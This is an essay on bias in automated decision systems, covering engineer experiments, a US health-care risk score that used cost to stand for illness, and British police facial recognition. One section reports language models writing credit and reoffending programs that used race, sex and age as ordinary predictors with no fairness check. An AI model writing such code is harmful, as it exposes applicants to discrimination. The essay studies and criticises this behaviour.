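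The experiment gave the engineers few opportunities to introduce personal prejudice. The researchers had already decided that the programs should predict a mathematics score, and they supplied the features, so none of the 400 engineers made a choice like the invented bank's decision to count late payment as risk. Unusually, the engineers' reward also depended on how well their programs did on a representative test group. A developer whose company tests programs on the same skewed files it trains them on gets no reward for correcting the skew.

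Cowgill and colleagues say that many of their results may be specific to their setting. The study also does not appear to have been through journal peer review. In a CV from May, Cowgill (2026) still lists it as a 2020 conference paper.

In *Studying human-to-computer bias transference*, Johansen, Pedersen and Johansen (2021) tested what happens when the instructions leave more open. They recruited people from three kinds of educational background, some novices and some proficient programmers, and asked them to imagine programming a task with incomplete requirements. Participants could justify their choices with one of three rationales, each matching one of the backgrounds. The researchers presented the experiment as a study of natural language in programming, and hid metaphors in a story about a philosopher to nudge participants towards one rationale or another.

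People's backgrounds influenced their choices, and the hidden metaphors strengthened or weakened that influence. The result is suggestive, but nobody wrote working code, and the experiment did not examine racial or sexual prejudice. Because the researchers could not assign people's education at random, other differences between the three groups may explain part of the result. The experiment supports the idea that people fill gaps in a specification with their existing habits of thought. If they do, the engineers in the mathematics task may have seemed interchangeable partly because their specification had so few gaps.

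### Diverse teams and bias training as remedies

These results give no reason to expect fairer code from a company that replaces a male engineer with a female one and changes nothing else. This is unsurprising, since women also grow up with the common beliefs about women. In a separate field experiment on hiring for a programming job, employers expected female applicants to perform worse than male ones, although their actual skills did not differ significantly. Female employers held this belief most strongly.

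Mixed teams may still be worth having. The averaging result supports them, but the researchers calculated it from programs that people wrote alone. To get the same benefit, a company would have to pay two engineers to build the same model independently, which few do. Supporters of diverse teams usually argue instead that someone who has been harmed by a rule will notice when colleagues propose a bad target or an unfair feature. They may well be right, but the experiment could not test this because the target and features were set in advance. Applicants also have a right to equal access to engineering jobs, regardless of how diversity affects the code.

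The results of a later experiment seem, at first, more encouraging for training. In *'It wasn't me'*, Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024) randomly gave 263 programmers in the United States one of two texts about their role. One stressed that people steer technology and are responsible for it, and the other that technology develops by itself. Programmers who read about human responsibility reported stronger intentions to correct bias in AI. The effect was concentrated among those who favour a hierarchy between social groups, while egalitarian programmers reported strong intentions whichever text they read.

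So an appeal to responsibility seems to reach the people one would most want to reach. But the researchers measured intentions, which can be far from results. In the mathematics task, for example, many engineers had a reminder, a written method and a reward for accuracy, and still did not carry out the correction.

The content of the training also matters. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, describe simple reminders as among the most effective ways to get engineers to improve fairness, which seems more optimistic than the engineers' results justify. In their main experiment, Americans with management experience read business cases about AI for hiring and lending. The software in these cases produced some imbalance between groups, but less than the existing process did.

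Some of the managers then read an essay arguing that bias in AI is inescapable. Reading it lowered their recommendation to adopt the software by 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move an average manager to about the 39th percentile. A different essay, which compared algorithms with biased human decisions, raised recommendations by 0.19 standard deviations. The managers who turned away from AI feared lawsuits and bad publicity, and chose human review instead. Since human judgments are harder to audit, relying on them may lower a company's legal risk without making decisions fairer for anyone. A training course that teaches only that all algorithms are biased could have the same effect.

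### When a language model writes the program

Engineers now hand much of their coding to language models, which are trained on large amounts of other people's code. Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, asked ten language models to write programs for seven sensitive prediction tasks, including credit scoring, reoffending and employee performance. Each prompt listed attributes that the program might use. Some were ordinary, such as savings or education, others were sensitive, such as race, sex and age, and three were deliberately irrelevant, including the person's favourite colour.

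When the researchers asked for a machine learning system, the resulting programs used any given sensitive attribute about 88% of the time. When they asked for explicit if-statements, such as "if savings are below this amount, refuse", the figure was about 59%. The models selected among the listed attributes. Meta's Llama 3.3, for example, kept 89% of the sensitive ones but only 11% of the useless ones. Even when the prompt told the model to avoid sensitive attributes, machine learning programs still contained more of them than if-statements did.

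Bui and colleagues go too far in treating the presence of a sensitive attribute as bias. Deleting the ethnicity column did not make the invented bank's model fair, and in the simulation of American college admissions, using race helped black applicants. The prompt also told the models they could use any attribute on the list. More worryingly, when the researchers checked a sample of the programs by hand, every one used the sensitive attribute as an ordinary predictor, with no step to test for unfairness or correct it.

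A bank that ran such a program with race as an input would risk a finding of direct discrimination, even if its engineer had not read that line of the code. The percentages may already be out of date, as most of the models tested were open-weight ones from 2024 and 2025.

### Whose views a chatbot reflects

The makers of a chatbot choose its training text, its raters and the raters' instructions, so they have far more freedom than the engineers in the experiment had. If makers' views influence any AI systems, they should influence chatbots.

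Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, looked for such prejudices by asking 19 language models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, from heads of government to comedians. They did not ask the models for opinions, because answers to political questionnaires change with the wording of the question. Each model wrote its descriptions in whichever of the six official United Nations languages it supported. In a fresh conversation, they then showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. For example, Claude rated its description of Edward Snowden, who leaked secrets about American surveillance, as neutral.

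The researchers also tagged each person with political positions, such as being for or against the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each of the 61 tags. A single dimension, running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7% of the variation between combinations of model and language. Google's Gemini was near the progressive end, and Jais and Silma, two models made for Arabic speakers, were at the conservative nationalist end. American models prompted in English gave their most distinctive high ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models prompted in Chinese gave theirs mostly to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

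That last comparison changes both the maker and the language. A model that answers in Chinese draws heavily on what Chinese writers have written, whoever built it, and Buyl and colleagues found that the differences between regions generally resembled those between the regions' main languages. The models could therefore have inherited the pattern from their data without any decision by the companies. Each model also graded its own descriptions, so a difference in ratings may come from how the models grade rather than how they describe people.

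When Buyl and colleagues compared only American models, all in English, language could not explain the differences between them. The models still differed significantly on progressive values, so something about the individual companies must matter, whether their choice of training text or their later training.

Testing the same model before and after post-training, the stage that uses people's judgments, helps locate the source of bias. Six of seven AI labs produced models that shifted at this stage in the direction associated with the developer's own country or region. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was neutral towards China before post-training and favoured it afterwards by odds of about 18 to 1. The language of the prompt still mattered, though, as a model from the French company Mistral favoured France only when prompted in French.

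Even this does not show that the models reflect their creators' beliefs, because nobody measured those beliefs. China requires generative AI services to uphold socialist values, so an engineer in Hangzhou who privately admires the Hong Kong opposition would have to build much the same model as a colleague who does not. For most practical purposes, a company's instructions and the law behind them matter more than the opinions of its staff.

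### How raters and instructions shape the answers

A slight preference among raters can have a large effect on the model. Suppose that raters comparing two answers to a political question pick answer A over answer B 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In the standard mathematical account of this training, it multiplies the model's odds of giving A rather than B by 1.5 raised to some power. The developers set that power when they decide how far the training may move the model from its earlier behaviour.

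If the power is 1, a model that used to give the two answers equally often will now give A 60% of the time, the same share as in the raters' judgments. If it is 10, the multiplier is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the model will give A about 98% of the time, even though 40% of the judgments favored the other answer. Real training is messier than the formula, but the formula shows how a mild preference among a few hundred contractors can become the answer that nearly all of a model's millions of users get. Developers choose who the contractors are, what their instructions tell them to reward, and how strongly training shifts the model toward the preferred answers.

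In February 2024, users asked Google's Gemini image generator for pictures of German soldiers of the Second World War, and it produced some with black and Asian faces. Google then stopped it from generating images of people. Earlier image generators had often shown white men when asked for a doctor or a chief executive, and Google was trying to avoid that inherited bias. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president, explained that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong.

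Good measurements are harder to find for the newest models. By the time the study by Buyl and colleagues appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in early 2026 (Dolan 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*), newer versions had replaced the 2024 models it covers. Researchers are also looking for a firmer standard than a model's grading of its own prose. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, de Jong and colleagues 2026) compares the votes a model predicts with the votes that real parliaments recorded.

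Article 26 of the Covenant prohibits discrimination based on political opinion. A chatbot that describes one politician more warmly than another does not by itself deny anybody a right, but the same leaning could deny job applicants a right if an employer used the model to rank them and some mentioned party work on their CVs. Buyl and colleagues doubt that any regulator could enforce neutrality, partly because people disagree about what neutrality is. According to Discover Magazine, they suggest that rules could instead require companies to be open about design choices that may affect a model's ideology. Companies could start by publishing their instructions for raters, which outsiders could read without access to the model.

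## The American health-care score that used cost to stand for illness

Unlike the engineers in the mathematics task, the maker of a widely used American health-care score could choose what its program would predict. It chose the cost of each patient's care in the following year. Hospitals and insurers used the score to select people for "high-risk care management", which gives patients with complex illnesses a team of dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce because they are expensive, and the aim was to give them to the patients who most needed care.

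Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. By industry estimates, tools of this kind are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year. *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health* puts this one product's reach at over 70 million.

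### Two equally ill patients

Carol, who is white, and Ruth, who is Black, are hypothetical patients of the same age with the same four chronic conditions. Carol sees specialists regularly, and her insurer pays about $2,000 a year for each condition. Ruth works shifts, lives two bus rides from the clinic and often misses appointments, so her insurer pays about $1,600 for each. Next year Carol's care will cost about $8,000 and Ruth's about $6,400.

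A program that predicts cost perfectly will give these two figures. If the hospital offers a nurse to everyone who scores $8,000 or above, Carol gets one and Ruth does not. Ruth would need a fifth condition to reach the threshold, so at a score of exactly $8,000, patients like her have five conditions while patients like Carol have four.

The program can do this without data on anyone's race. Ruth's small bills last year predict small bills next year, and a white patient with the same job and the same bus journey would score just as low. The score disadvantages Black patients as a group because more of them are in Ruth's position. The real product used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. Its maker deliberately left race out.

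### What the hospital's records showed

Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a large academic hospital that used the score. They could see the score's inputs, its target and what later happened to the patients, which outside researchers rarely can. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. All of them were insured, so lack of insurance cannot explain the results. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the program if their scores were in the top 3%, and it asked family doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

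At the threshold for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Counts like these can miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor, because a condition enters the records only after a diagnosis. But laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia in Black patients than in white patients with the same scores. Based on earlier diabetes research, the difference in blood sugar alone would correspond to a 30% difference in death rates.

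The gap in spending was also real. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Less of the money went on specialists and planned hospital surgery and more on emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if they were getting treatment late. Obermeyer and colleagues mention poverty, transport, childcare, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors as possible causes. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black. Prejudice may therefore have helped to lower spending on Black patients, but not necessarily prejudice among programmers.

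### Why an accuracy test would miss it

Calibration, a common check on risk scores, tests whether people with the same score go on to have the same outcome. This score passed that check for cost. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A test of the cost predictions for racial bias would have found very little, and no obvious advantage for white patients.

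Collier's test at St George's would not have worked either, because there was no entry for race to change. The insurance records correctly stated what each patient's care had cost, unlike the records at the invented bank, where collections staff recorded the same conduct differently for different customers. To find the fault, someone had to compare the scores with how ill the patients were, which the program had not been built to predict.

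The programmers could have chosen cost without being prejudiced. Insurers already have the figures for every patient, and care management is partly meant to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable. The Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used products of this kind by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies built similar tools. A different team would probably have chosen the same target.

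The argument for using cost is weaker than it looks, because care management mainly works by preventing sudden deterioration, and it increases some kinds of spending, such as primary care. The hospital wants to know how much each patient would gain from having a nurse. A count of illnesses doesn't quite measure that either, since a very sick patient may gain less than a moderately sick one. Estimating the gain would require evidence on how similar patients fare with and without the program, which is much harder to get than a bill or a diagnosis.

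### What happens when the target changes

The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly replaced a white patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, stopping when the next two patients were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A real program would probably produce a smaller change. The simulation used illnesses recorded in the year after the score's input data, and a real program would have to predict those illnesses. It also ignored sick white patients below the threshold, who would have an equally good claim to a place.

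A second experiment is a better guide to what developers could achieve. The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, each without race and each with a different target. They then tested the models on patients whom they had kept out of the training data. These are the results for the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
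|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the model's target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group it selected. That group accounted for more of the chronic illness and less of the cost. A hospital that compared products only on how well they predicted cost would buy the model that targeted cost.

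Review by doctors did little to correct the score and was a poor substitute for giving it a better target to predict. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have given 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on practical matters such as where patients went for care, so these figures do not measure the doctors' judgment alone.

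### The manufacturer's reply

Obermeyer and colleagues do not name the manufacturer, which they contacted only after completing their analysis. They report that the company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the result. On one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

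The researchers and the company then kept the same inputs and training process but replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. They planned to use an improved target in a future version, and the researchers worked on it without pay.

The 84% figure therefore comes from a trial on company data and does not establish that any hospital received a corrected product. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 commentary, describes the corrected algorithm as much fairer and more accurate. But in the hospital experiment, at least, predicting illness more accurately meant predicting cost less accurately. The commentary also stresses that the original findings came from one medical centre, which is too cautious because the company found the same problem nationwide.

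It suggests that developers may not have understood how unequal access to care affects a cost prediction, that compliance staff may have lacked training in fairness measures, and that doctors may not have known why a Black patient's score was low. Training in fairness measures would not have been enough, since a standard measure applied to cost made the score look fair. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) proposes that developers draw a diagram of causes and effects before they build a model. If the data don't include access to care, they should work out how it could affect costs. Such a diagram would have led the developers to ask that question here, but only if someone had included access to care in it.

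Recent articles on clinical AI still use this score as a standard example, but patient records from 2013 to 2015 cannot show whether the products hospitals use now have the same fault. A hospital can check its own product by asking the supplier what it was trained to predict and then comparing the health of Black and white patients who have the same score.

### The right to health

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, recognises everyone's right to "the highest attainable standard of physical and mental health". States may realise this right gradually, as their resources allow, so it does not guarantee Ruth a nurse. But the treaty's ban on discrimination applies immediately. If a health system gives nurses to some patients, it may not pass over others who are equally ill because of their race, and a neutral-looking rule with that effect needs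 a good justification. Predicting cost is hard to justify when predicting something else identifies more of the illness and excludes fewer Black patients.

The United States signed this treaty in 1977 but has not ratified it. It has ratified the convention on racial discrimination, which covers medical care and applies to discriminatory effects as well as purposes. But it declared that the convention's provisions are not self-executing, so a patient like Ruth generally cannot rely on them directly in American courts and depends on domestic law instead.

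### The federal rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act (2010) forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. The regulation *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) bars hospitals and insurers from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify any tool whose inputs measure one of those characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using it.

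These last two duties took effect on 1 May 2025, according to *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations* (2024), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) counts risk assessment and screening tools among those covered, as the law firm Manatt explains in *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, so the rule appears to cover a score like this one.

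The rule fits this kind of bias poorly because it requires hospitals to look at a tool's inputs, and the problem was what the score predicted, which was cost. The score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have come under the duty to identify risky tools only because it used age and sex. Without those inputs, the general ban would still have applied, but the hospital would have had no specific duty to look for the problem.

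The rule on decision tools remains in force. In *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a court struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but the others still apply, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programs, and Section 1557 relies on Title VI for its ban on discrimination on those grounds. In July 2026, however, HHS removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, so it now enforces Title VI only against intentional discrimination.

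LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, points out that a 2001 Supreme Court decision had already stopped individuals from suing over disparate impact under Title VI. That left enforcement by the government, which HHS has now ended. LeadingAge adds that the change applies only to Title VI. HHS's announcement did not explain how the change affects Section 1557, so it is unclear whether a hospital would break the law by using a score that unintentionally disadvantages Black patients.

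HHS argued that the old provisions encouraged racial balancing, and the director of its civil rights office said it would not pressure hospitals "to sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". The correction to this score did not sort anyone by race, since neither the old model nor the new one was given patients' race. But the researchers had to compare Black and white patients to find the problem. When the Justice Department made a similar change earlier, the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, warned that discriminatory effects in health care would become harder to identify and remedy.

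HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. If a hospital measures the gap and keeps using the score, its own figures could become evidence against it, so the new policy may discourage hospitals from measuring the gap at all.

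## Police facial recognition in Britain

Police facial recognition software checks whether two photographs show the same person. Hardly anybody disputes that target, unlike that of the American health-care score, which predicted cost instead of illness, but the software can still make far more mistakes about one group than another. British police use it in two ways. In live facial recognition, cameras scan everyone who walks past and compare their faces with a watchlist of wanted or missing people. In a retrospective search, an officer takes a still image, perhaps from a shop's security camera, and looks for the same face among custody photographs, which police take of people they arrest. Either way, a wrong match can lead the police to question an innocent person.

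### From a face to a match

The software finds a face in the picture and turns it into a list of numbers that describe its features. It compares this list with the list for each photograph on file and gives each pair a similarity score. If the score passes a set threshold, the software reports a match. The manufacturer usually suggests a threshold, but the police can change it in most systems, as the Court of Appeal explained in *R (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020).

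Suppose 10,000 white women and 10,000 Black women walk past a camera, and none of them is wanted. With the threshold at 0.6, the software wrongly flags 5 of the white women and 60 of the Black women, so the false positive rates are 0.05% and 0.6%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 cuts the wrongful matches to 0 and 6. But wanted people also score lower on a bad day, when they have aged or turned their heads. If the software recognises 95 out of 100 wanted people at 0.6 and only 80 at 0.7, the higher threshold lets 15 more of them walk by. (All these figures are invented.)

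Both groups face the same threshold, so the difference must come from the scores. Developers train the software on many photographs of many people, adjusting it until two pictures of one person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. If the training photographs include few Black women, the software is poorly trained to tell one Black woman from another. Their lists end up close together, so strangers get high scores. A force could in theory give each group its own threshold, but the software would have to sort people by race and treat them differently because of it, which looks a lot like direct discrimination.

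If the test photographs also include few Black women, the overall error rate can hide the problem, just as the invented bank's overall accuracy hid its model's mistakes about minority borrowers.

### Gender Shades and the American tests

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru made this point famous in *Gender Shades* (2018). They assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and tested how accurately products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classified each face as male or female. The products' highest error rates were 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Suresh and Guttag's figures on the low shares of darker-skinned women in two standard photo collections come from the same study.

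The 34.7% error rate is for guessing a stranger's sex, a different task from matching two faces, though people often quote it as the error rate of facial recognition. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 matching algorithms on about 18 million photographs. When the software compared one photograph with another, false positives were often 10 to 100 times more common for some groups than for others, with high rates for African and East Asian faces and for women. Several algorithms from Chinese developers did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs matters. The best products for searching a whole database showed no detectable gap in false positives, so the problem is not inherent in the technology.

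### The Bridges case

South Wales Police began using live facial recognition in 2017 with NeoFace Watch, made by the Japanese company NEC. The force may have scanned 500,000 faces over about 50 deployments. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, said the cameras had captured his face twice, once in a shopping street and once outside a defence exhibition. He sued, partly on equality grounds, with the support of Liberty, a human rights organisation.

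He relied on the public sector equality duty, and did not allege that the software was biased or that the police had discriminated against anyone. The duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. It governs how an authority reaches a decision, but does not dictate the result. The authority must consider equality both before and after it adopts a policy. It cannot delegate this duty, and it must take reasonable steps to get any information it needs but lacks. The duty grew out of the inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager whose case the London police had mishandled. Its purpose is to make authorities look for unequal effects in policies that seem neutral.

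A lower court had found "an air of unreality" in Bridges's argument because there was no firm evidence that this software treated groups differently. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal rejected that reasoning. The force had no evidence of bias because it had never looked for any, and the equality duty made the police responsible for finding out. If Bridges had needed to prove indirect discrimination, he would have had to produce error rates for each group, which nobody had measured.

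The force's one check was a review by a police constable, Dominic Edgell, of 290 alerts from deployments in 2017 and 2018, of which 208 were false. White people accounted for 98% of the correct alerts and 98.5% of the false ones, and Edgell saw no sign of bias. But his figures left out everyone who passed the cameras without setting off an alert, so they cannot show whether the false positive rate differed between white people and others. About 205 of the false alerts concerned white people and 3 concerned others. If 100,000 people had passed and 1% of them were not white, the false positive rate would have been 0.3% for that group and 0.21% for white people. If 10% were not white, the rates would have been 0.03% and 0.23%.

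The force could not have supplied the missing numbers, because the system protected people's privacy by deleting the data of everyone it did not match. The judges accepted this, but said that the software might still have an inbuilt bias "which needs to be tested", so the force needed another way to check for it.

NEC would not disclose exactly what was in its training data, saying that this was commercially sensitive. One of its managers said the data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, answered that this was not enough to rule out bias. The court did not decide who was right. It called NEC's secrecy understandable but held that the secrecy did not release the police from a duty that was theirs alone. A buyer can still test software on its own photographs without seeing the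 maker's.

The police also argued that an officer always looks at both pictures before anybody acts on an alert. The judges answered that people make mistakes too, particularly when they identify strangers, and that the check did not show whether the software was biased. Another problem is that the innocent people the software flags for the officer to check are those who look most like the suspect.

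Bridges won on this ground and on two others concerning privacy and data protection. As a remedy, the court declared that the force had acted unlawfully. The judges said they hoped that all forces intending to use the technology would do everything reasonable to make sure their software had no racial or gender bias.

### What the official tests found

London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police then had the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, test NeoFace. According to Computer Weekly, the 2023 results for live use showed one false match per 6,000 people with a watchlist of 10,000 faces, and one per 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. Those rates applied at a threshold of 0.6, a setting that the police controlled. At that level or above, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy noted, differences by race, age and sex were not statistically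 significant. At 0.58 and 0.56, significantly more Black people than white or Asian people had a false match.

The software for retrospective searches did much worse. Forces search the Police National Database, which they share, with a program from the German company Cognitec. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and hid them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of women and men from each of three ethnic groups. In some searches the volunteer's own picture was in the collection, and the question was whether the program would find it. In others the testers had left it out, so any match was a mistake. The table gives the share of searches with a correct match, followed by the share with a false one for each group. (Scores from different products are not comparable,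 so 0.8 here does not mean a stricter setting than 0.6 on NeoFace.)

| Threshold | Correct match, everyone | White men | White women | Asian men | Asian women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 20.9% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
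| 0.70 | 99.8% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 38.6% | 48.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the average false positive rate was 2.7%, which doesn't reflect the rate for either Black women or white men. Newspapers reported that Black women were almost 100 times as likely as white women to produce a false match. That ratio is imprecise because the 0.1% rate for white women represents a single mistake in only about 800 such searches. One more would have halved the ratio, but the gap is far too large to be chance. At 0.7 the ratio falls to about five, even though that setting is much worse for Black women, so the ratio alone is a poor measure of the harm a threshold causes.

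Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false matches but made the rate of missed matches unequal. The program missed 2% of Asian people who were in the collection, 9% of white people and 13% of Black people. A miss in a criminal investigation benefits the suspect, who goes unidentified, at the expense of the victim.

A false match harms the people whose custody photographs come up, rather than the person in the searched image, who is usually an unknown suspect. Those harmed may include people who were never convicted. The laboratory estimated who would come up falsely if the suspects resembled the people British police arrest. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 9% of the top false candidates, though they are only about 1% of arrests in the groups studied. Asian men would make up 27%, against 7% of arrests, and white men 29%, against 69%. The laboratory also found that the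 mix of people the police search for can matter more than the bias in the program.

These rates will not be exactly the same in police work. The police database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, and if it resembles the arrest figures, most of them show white men. False candidates usually belong to the same group as the person in the image, so a white man has many more potential lookalikes there than in the test. At any threshold, errors in real searches are probably more common for everybody, and the gap between groups may be narrower.

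### The threshold that police chiefs raised and then lowered

Police chiefs knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025), reported that an earlier review by the laboratory had alerted them in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit, and the council reversed its order the following month.

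The drop from 56% to 14% does not measure how many of the lost leads were correct. With the laboratory's clear photographs, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 lost about 8 correct matches in every 100 and removed all the false ones. If police searches gave similar results, most of the lost leads were wrong. They may well not have, since officers often have only a blurred still, and a correct match to a poor picture gets a lower score. The council could have found out by checking how many of a sample of the lost leads pointed to the right person. Wilding and Boffey do not report that it did, and neither the council nor the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, would tell them what threshold forces now use.

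Unlike South Wales Police in 2017, the chiefs had the test results when they made their decision. The equality duty lets an authority decide how much weight to give equality once it has rigorously considered the effects, so returning to the lower threshold did not automatically breach the duty. The ban on indirect discrimination is harder to satisfy. The police would have to show that the lower threshold was necessary to catch offenders and that an intermediate setting would not have been enough. In the laboratory's test, a setting of 0.85 kept 97.4% of the correct matches with hardly any false ones. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights".

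The laboratory's report came out on 4 December 2025. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had learned of the bias only the week before, which it called disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, described "a concerning in-built bias". The Home Office said that trained officers review every result and that it had bought a replacement with "no statistically significant bias". By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people the police questioned because of a false match.

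The finding of "no statistically significant bias" comes from a test that included only 60 Black women. At 0.85, the laboratory recorded false matches in 1.2% of searches for Black women and in none for white people, and judged the variation too small to be statistically significant. With so few Black women in the test, a real difference of that size could easily go undetected.

### A wrongful stop and a narrow court case

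On 23 February 2024, a live camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a watchlist photograph of his brother. Officers stopped him, asked him to prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Software sometimes mismatches brothers of any race, so the incident alone does not show racial bias. It does show how little protection a human check may give, because the officers still doubted Thompson when they could see him in person.

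Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition and lost in April 2026. According to the official summary of the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the policy set clear enough limits on where the police could use the cameras and whom they could put on a watchlist. The claimants had not relied on the equality duty, and the judges remarked that the risk of race discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted", as Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* reported. The ruling therefore did not change the equality part of Bridges or decide whether the London system treats groups equally. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, thinks the narrow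 framing of the case left significant questions open. The claimants planned to appeal.

### The police case and the reply

The police argue that facial recognition catches dangerous people officers would otherwise miss. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits a pilot in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. Crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the year before, and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. Supporters can also point out that victims of these crimes have rights too, and that live matching at the right threshold has passed an independent test.

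The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people. The fall in crime is weaker evidence, because the Home Office does not compare Croydon with similar places that had no cameras. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras during the pilot, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). If one in 6,000 were wrongly matched, the cameras would have flagged about 78 innocent people, though the true number depends on the watchlist and the threshold. The argument would be much easier to settle if a force published its false alerts by ethnic group alongside its arrests.

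Facial recognition software can burden one group more even if its error rates are the same for every group. If police use the cameras mostly in districts where many Black people live, more Black people will pass them and more will face wrongful stops. Big Brother Watch wants the Metropolitan Police to stop using the cameras until Parliament has legislated. In August 2026, it joined seven other groups in asking Nottinghamshire Police to cancel its plan to introduce live cameras (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*).

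### The government's plans

On 4 November 2026 the government promised a specific law on police facial recognition, separate from the general AI law that the Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for. Police would have to use technologies that had passed rigorous independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. A statutory code would set standards for all forces, and a new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. The Home Office also described the replacement for the Cognitec program as proven "without bias", a stronger claim than its earlier one about statistical significance. It had expected the new program to be running in 2026, but forces will now get it from 2027.

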